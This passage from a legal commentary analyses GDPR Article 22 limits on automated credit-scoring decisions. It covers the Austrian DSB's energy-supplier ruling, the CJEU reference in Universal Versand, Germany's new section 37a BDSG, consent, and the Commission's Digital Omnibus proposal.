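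If the firm does not answer or answers too vaguely, a complaint to the supervisory authority is often a better next step than a civil claim. The authority can demand information from both firms, whereas a claimant in a German civil court may lose because they lack that information. In OQ's case, TeamBank told the regulator how it used the score. In the Austrian decision published by noyb, the complainant could point to an automated decision about a particular energy supply contract. The DSB gave the agency four weeks to provide a complete and intelligible answer. It also prohibited the agency from calculating scores on him for use in such decisions without his consent, but rejected his request for a similar ban on the energy supplier.

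## When may a firm decide with no human at all?

In the decision that noyb published, the DSB let the Austrian energy supplier keep its automated refusals because it considered them necessary for a contract. Contractual necessity is one of three exceptions in Article 22(2), along with authorisation by law and explicit consent. Most firms will prefer it because it requires neither a statute nor the customer's consent. But lawyers disagree about what "necessary" means, and the CJEU is now considering the question in *Universal Versand* (C-568/25).

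### Refused within a minute

The supplier, Unsere Wasserkraft, sells electricity and gas throughout Austria. On 17 October 2023 a service company applied for a contract on behalf of a customer. Within a minute, Unsere Wasserkraft sent an email welcoming him and another refusing him because of his credit standing. It relied on the RiskIndicator, a score from the credit agency KSV1870 on which higher values mean higher risk. The customer said his score was 403. The Datenschutzbehörde (DSB) inferred from one of the supplier's letters that its software refused anyone scoring 400 or more. KSV1870 later reviewed his score by hand and improved it.

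Unsere Wasserkraft argued that the refusal had no significant effect, because the customer had found another supplier. The DSB disagreed, since the search had taken time and cost him money, and the other supplier's contract was less favourable. It also found that cancelling a contract a minute after concluding it had a legal effect, especially when the contract was for household energy. Under the SCHUFA test, KSV1870's score was a decision too, so both firms needed an exception.

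KSV1870 met none of the exceptions in Article 22(2). The customer had not consented, and he and the agency had never intended to conclude a contract with each other. The agency relied on section 152 of the Austrian Trade Act, which covers credit agencies, but the DSB found nothing in it that permits automated decisions. KSV1870 also objected that it had calculated the score two months before the SCHUFA ruling. The DSB replied that the CJEU's interpretation of a provision applies from the date the provision took effect unless the CJEU limits it in time, and the court had not done so in SCHUFA.

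Unsere Wasserkraft could rely on the contract exception. The DSB accepted that a supplier has to check before delivery whether customers can pay, and that demanding payment in advance would hurt its ability to compete.

The combined result is odd, because the supplier may automatically refuse a customer based on a score that the agency may not lawfully calculate. If the DSB treats all customers this way, the exception will be of little use to the supplier unless it calculates its own scores or the agency obtains consent.

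Unsere Wasserkraft also had to inform the customer, even under the exception. Its privacy notice did not mention automated decisions, and the company had told him that Article 22 did not apply. The DSB ordered it to explain the logic involved within four weeks, to the same standard as KSV1870. The parties had four weeks to appeal to the Federal Administrative Court, and an appeal normally suspends the DSB's orders.

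### Eighteen employees

Unsere Wasserkraft receives 6,000 to 10,000 applications a month. The DSB took the lower figure and allowed 30 minutes for each application, which it called a deliberately low estimate. This gives 3,000 hours a month, or the work of about 18 full-time employees. The DSB thought it unreasonable to expect the supplier to employ so many people just to check new applications.

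The calculation is correct. Eighteen employees would each work 167 hours a month, or 38.5 hours a week, with no allowance for holidays or illness. The supplier would need about 30 employees for 10,000 applications.

The conclusion is less convincing, because the DSB did not compare the cost with the supplier's income. At half an hour per application, a supplier with 60 applications a month would need 30 hours of work, less than a fifth of one employee's time, and could hardly call that unreasonable. A supplier with a hundred times as many applications would need a hundred times as much work, but it would also have roughly a hundred times as many new customers to pay for it. Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), a committee report on Germany's new scoring rules, assumes €34 an hour for handling complaints about scores.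 At that rate, each application would cost €17. This may or may not be too much for an energy contract, but that doesn't depend on the number of applications. If volume alone justified automation, Article 22 would give the least protection against the firms that decide about the most people.

Unsere Wasserkraft could reply that hiring and training 18 people is a burden in itself, that the number of applications varies by thousands from month to month, and that customers would go to a competitor that answers faster. These are better arguments than volume alone, and a court could ask for evidence of each.

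The DSB also assumed that an employee would have to examine every application. Its reasoning does not address the option of letting software accept customers and having employees review only the applications it would refuse. If these were one in ten, employees would review 600 applications a month, which would take 300 hours, less than the work of two full-time employees. Automatic acceptances would still need an exception, since a new contract has a legal effect, but they would be much easier to justify.

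The DSB was also satisfied with the safeguards under Article 22(3). The customer had been able to put his case, and on 10 January 2024, twelve weeks after the refusal, the supplier offered him a different, more expensive tariff. The DSB found that he had already signed with a competitor because of the long gap, but it did not hold the offer's failure against the supplier. He had argued that he should have had the Article 22(3) rights before the refusal. The DSB rightly rejected this, because later human intervention requires a decision to have been made first. But a firm that may skip prior human review because it has too many applicants should at least offer later human intervention quickly, particularly for something a household can't do without.

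### What has to be necessary?

When the DSB counted employees, it assumed that automation itself must be necessary. Article 22(2)(a) is less clear, because it only requires that "the decision" be necessary for entering into or performing a contract. The commentator Martini considers it possible to look only at the decision. A lender would then have to show that it needed to decide whether the applicant could repay, and it would not matter whether software or an employee did so. Another commentator, Buchner, says the automated decision itself must be necessary.

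Martini's reading is closer to the text but leaves little of the prohibition. Every lender has to decide whether to lend and every employer whom to hire, so almost any automated decision about a contract would qualify for the exception as long as the check was related to the contract. The person would be left with the safeguards in Article 22(3). Buchner's reading fits the purpose of Article 22 better. The article prohibits these decisions because no human takes part, so a firm that wants an exception should have to explain why it can't involve a human.

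Buchner's reading has its own difficulty. A firm can nearly always hire more people, so someone has to decide how much effort is reasonable. The DSB tried to do so on 25 September 2025 with its figure of 18 employees, six weeks after the Austrian Supreme Court had referred the same problem to the CJEU.

### Invoice refused, order accepted

The Supreme Court's case concerns Universal Versand, an Austrian mail-order company in the Otto group. The Verein für Konsumenteninformation (VKI), a consumer association, wants the courts to stop the company from deciding automatically who may pay by invoice or in instalments, unless customers have explicitly consented and can contest the result. Oberster Gerichtshof's *Verzoek om een prejudiciële beslissing* (2025), a Dutch translation of the order of 13 August 2025, contains the facts and questions.

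Universal receives 50,000 to 60,000 orders a month, worth €650 on average. Customers choose to pay about 60% of them by invoice and 31% in instalments, which Universal calls "unsafe" methods because it delivers before it has the money. When a new customer chooses one of these, Universal's software sends a query to a credit agency:

- Unknown to the agency: the software refuses the chosen method.
- Red: the software refuses the chosen method.
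- Yellow: an employee looks in the database and decides whether to release the order, and on what conditions.
- Green: the software accepts the order.

A refusal never affects the order itself. The customer can still have the goods by paying with a credit card or PayPal.

Universal also describes an internal rating in its privacy notice. The rating can use the customer's address, age, ordering method and choice of products. According to the notice, people who pay for their email service are statistically less likely to default than people with a free one. Customers may ask for a manual check, state their view and contest the result.

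VKI lost in Salzburg and, in November 2024, on appeal in Linz. The appeal court held that limiting the payment methods has no significant effect while reasonable ones remain. It added that automation was necessary in any case, because people could not check so many orders and customers expect an immediate answer. VKI appealed again, and the Supreme Court asked the CJEU for a preliminary ruling:

| Question | What the CJEU has to decide | The Supreme Court's own view |
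|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does refusing invoice or instalment payment, but not the order, have a legal or similarly significant effect? | Probably not, if other reasonable methods remain |
| 2(a) | Must the credit check have a direct, objective link to the purpose of the contract? | If so, the link exists here |
| 2(b) | Must the data be objectively suitable for predicting default, and who has to prove this? | They must be suitable; no view on who has to prove it |
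| 3 | Must automation itself be necessary? | Yes |
| 3(a) | If so, does it matter whether people could decide with reasonable effort, and what weight do the number of orders and customers' wish for an instant answer have? | Reasonable effort matters; open on volume and speed |

The order does not include the question of whether the company must offer human review, although CADE's *Austrian Supreme Court asks EU’s top court to clarify rules* lists it as a further question. The Austrian courts would themselves have to check whether Universal's arrangements satisfy Article 22(3).

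The other questions arise only if the CJEU answers yes to the first. If it shares the Supreme Court's initial view, VKI loses and the meaning of "necessary" may remain unsettled.

The Oberster Gerichtshof is not certain about that view, noting that a decision on how a contract comes about, and not only whether it does, might have a legal effect. In SCHUFA, the CJEU treated the refusal of a loan as a significant effect, and VKI argues that refusing instalments is comparable. This argument is stronger for instalments than for invoices. A customer who is refused payment by invoice has to find the money a little sooner, but being allowed to pay by card doesn't help a customer who needs instalments because she does not have €650, so for her the refusal amounts to losing the order. The CJEU could distinguish between the two, although the first question mentions them together. German higher courts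 have already held that having to pay an online shop in advance is not a serious enough effect.

Question 2(b) could cause problems for Universal even if it wins the argument about volume. The Supreme Court does not see why Universal has to refuse people just because the agency has no record of them, when it could first assess them using the information in their order. The court also doesn't know which data go into the ratings of known customers, because Universal has not said. If Universal has to prove that its data are suitable, it will have to disclose and defend each item, including the email provider if the rating uses it. If VKI has to prove that the data are unsuitable, it faces the same problem as the drivers in Amsterdam, since only the company knows what its software does.

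On question 3(a), Universal would need 135 full-time employees by the DSB's method, because 45,000 orders a month on invoice or in instalments, at half an hour each, would take 22,500 hours. VKI says that a company must employ enough people to handle its orders. But Universal already employs people to decide the yellow cases, so it would be more useful to know how many red and unknown customers they would also have to handle.

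Universal checks a customer's credit only after the customer has chosen a risky way to pay, which strengthens its case. The German supervisory authorities reject checking customers first and then hiding the invoice option from those with poor scores, in the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Keine Bonitätsprüfung vor Auswahl der Zahlart (antizipierte Zahlartensteuerung)* (2026), a resolution of 26 November. A shop must show every payment method it generally offers, and it doesn't need to know a customer's credit standing while the customer might still choose a safe method. The resolution concerns the legal grounds for using the data at all, not Article 22, but the argument also fits Article 22(2)(a). An automated decision is hardly necessary for a contract if the customer could have removed the need for it by paying with a card.

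No Advocate General's opinion or judgment in the case had appeared by early December 2026.

### A law that permits scoring

Credit agencies can rarely use the contract exception because they have no contract with the people they score, so they depend on legislation or consent. SCHUFA relied on section 31 of the German Federal Data Protection Act, which set conditions for using scores. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that this section was compatible with EU law, and the CJEU set out what a valid national rule would need.

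Member states may create exceptions under Article 22(2)(b), but they may not write their own rules on when firms can process personal data, because Article 6 of the GDPR lists all the legal grounds for doing so. Section 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act did not clearly state that it was an exception to Article 22. It also did not expressly give people the right to contest a decision or reach a human, which the CJEU requires of any such law.

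A government bill that the Deutscher Bundestag received in 2024 would already have replaced section 31, in response to the SCHUFA ruling, but section 31 stayed in force. The second attempt succeeded as part of a law on consumer credit. The new section 37a has applied since 20 November 2026. In the version that the Bundestag's legal affairs committee adopted in April, it allows solely automated decisions using two kinds of scores: those that predict a person's behaviour for a decision about a contract, and those in which credit agencies assess ability and willingness to pay using information about debts. A score qualifies only if its maker does not use any of the following:

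- especially sensitive data, such as health data
- age, sex, name or data from social networks
- payments into and out of bank accounts
- addresses

The score may not concern a minor, and the data must be demonstrably relevant under a recognised statistical method. An agency may count an unpaid debt only in certain cases, for example if a court has confirmed it, or if the debtor has received two written reminders and a warning and has not disputed the debt.

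Section 37a(4) also requires more explanation than the CJEU expressly did in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. On request, whoever produces the score must disclose the weighting of the criteria that influenced it most, how informative the score is, and who received it. They must keep this information for a year, so an agency can no longer avoid answering a request by deleting its records after a few weeks.

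Under section 37a(5), the person may contest a decision, state a view and obtain "a decision by a natural person". This wording is more precise than the "human intervention" of Article 22(3), because an employee who merely passes the complaint on has not decided anything. The committee expected about 20,000 such challenges a year and 15 minutes of work for each, including gathering the data and writing the reply. Although this was a cost estimate and not a standard for the review, it suggests that the legislators did not expect the review to be very thorough.

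The ban on addresses was the most disputed part. Section 31 had allowed agencies to use addresses as long as the score did not rest on them alone. The committee thought this rule was easy to circumvent and did too little against discrimination. The industry association Bitkom (2026) supported the aim of legal certainty but said the draft did not achieve it, and objected to a ban without exceptions. The text does not define address data, so agencies and consumers may disagree about whether it includes the number of times someone has moved.

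A firm may also be able to avoid section 37a's list of prohibited data by relying on the contract or consent exception, which section 37a does not change. A German shop with a rating like Universal's could not use age and address under section 37a, but might argue that its decision was necessary for the contract. The German supervisory authorities have tried to limit this in Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026). They regard section 37a as an exception to Article 22 and not as a legal ground for processing data, so every score also needs a ground under Article 6. They say firms should consider the lists in section 37a when assessing that ground, even for scores that do not lead to an automated decision. Their position does not bind the courts, which may ask why a list that the legislators attached to one exception should affect the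 others.

### Can a customer simply agree?

The far-right AfD opposed section 37a partly because of the third exception. Its members argued that if the law makes scores less informative, lenders will ask applicants to consent to the use of more data, and applicants will agree to get better terms. The AfD concluded that the new rules would have little effect. The prediction about lenders is plausible, but the AfD assumed that such consent would be valid.

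Consent must be explicit, informed and freely given. In its resolution on payment methods, the Datenschutzkonferenz says that consent in a shop's standard terms is usually invalid, because customers have not clearly expressed it, do not know enough about what they are accepting, or have no real choice. A shop that asks for consent separately and visibly must tell customers how to conclude the contract through the same sales channel without consenting.

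The resolution deals with consent to an early credit check, but a firm that wants consent to an automated decision can hardly face a lower standard. If an online lender turns away applicants who do not agree to a decision by software, an applicant who needs the loan has no real choice. Consent is much more likely to be free if applicants can choose to have an employee decide instead, on the same terms.

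Offering a human decision to people who decline consent weakens the lender's position under the contract exception, because it shows that people can make these decisions. The lender could still argue that its staff can handle the few who decline but not every applicant. Consent is therefore more useful to a firm that already has some human reviewers than to one that wants none.

### The proposal to change the wording

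The Commission tried to settle the dispute about "necessary" and give firms more legal certainty in the Digital Omnibus of November 2025. Its draft of Article 22 replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a rule on when such decisions are allowed, and stated that the contract exception applies even if a human could also decide. The German law firm Loschelder (2025) reported sharp criticism of the Omnibus as a whole and doubts about whether it would help innovation.

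The EU's data protection regulators gave a joint opinion on the package in February 2026. The governments' October position does not change the structure of Article 22 and keeps only the clarification about contracts.

That clarification about contracts would matter more in practice than the new structure. The CJEU already reads Article 22(1) as a prohibition with three exceptions, so a text that allowed automated decisions "only" in the same three cases would have changed little beyond removing the word "right". With the clarification, the answer to the Supreme Court's third question would be no. Unsere Wasserkraft would no longer have to show that it needed 18 more employees, and a lender with 40 applications a month could automate its refusals as freely as one with 40,000.

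Firms can reasonably argue for the change because they would know in advance whether they may automate, without guessing how many employees a court will expect them to hire, and customers would still have the safeguards in Article 22(3). But customers would have to use those safeguards themselves, whereas prior human review also protects people who never complain. Someone who is refused would need to notice that software had decided, object, and wait for an answer, as the energy customer did for weeks while he needed a supplier.

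If the Parliament also accepts the clarification, a credit check will still need a link to the contract, and the dispute about whether the data are suitable will remain. The change could affect Universal Versand after the CJEU rules, because VKI is asking for an order about the company's future conduct.
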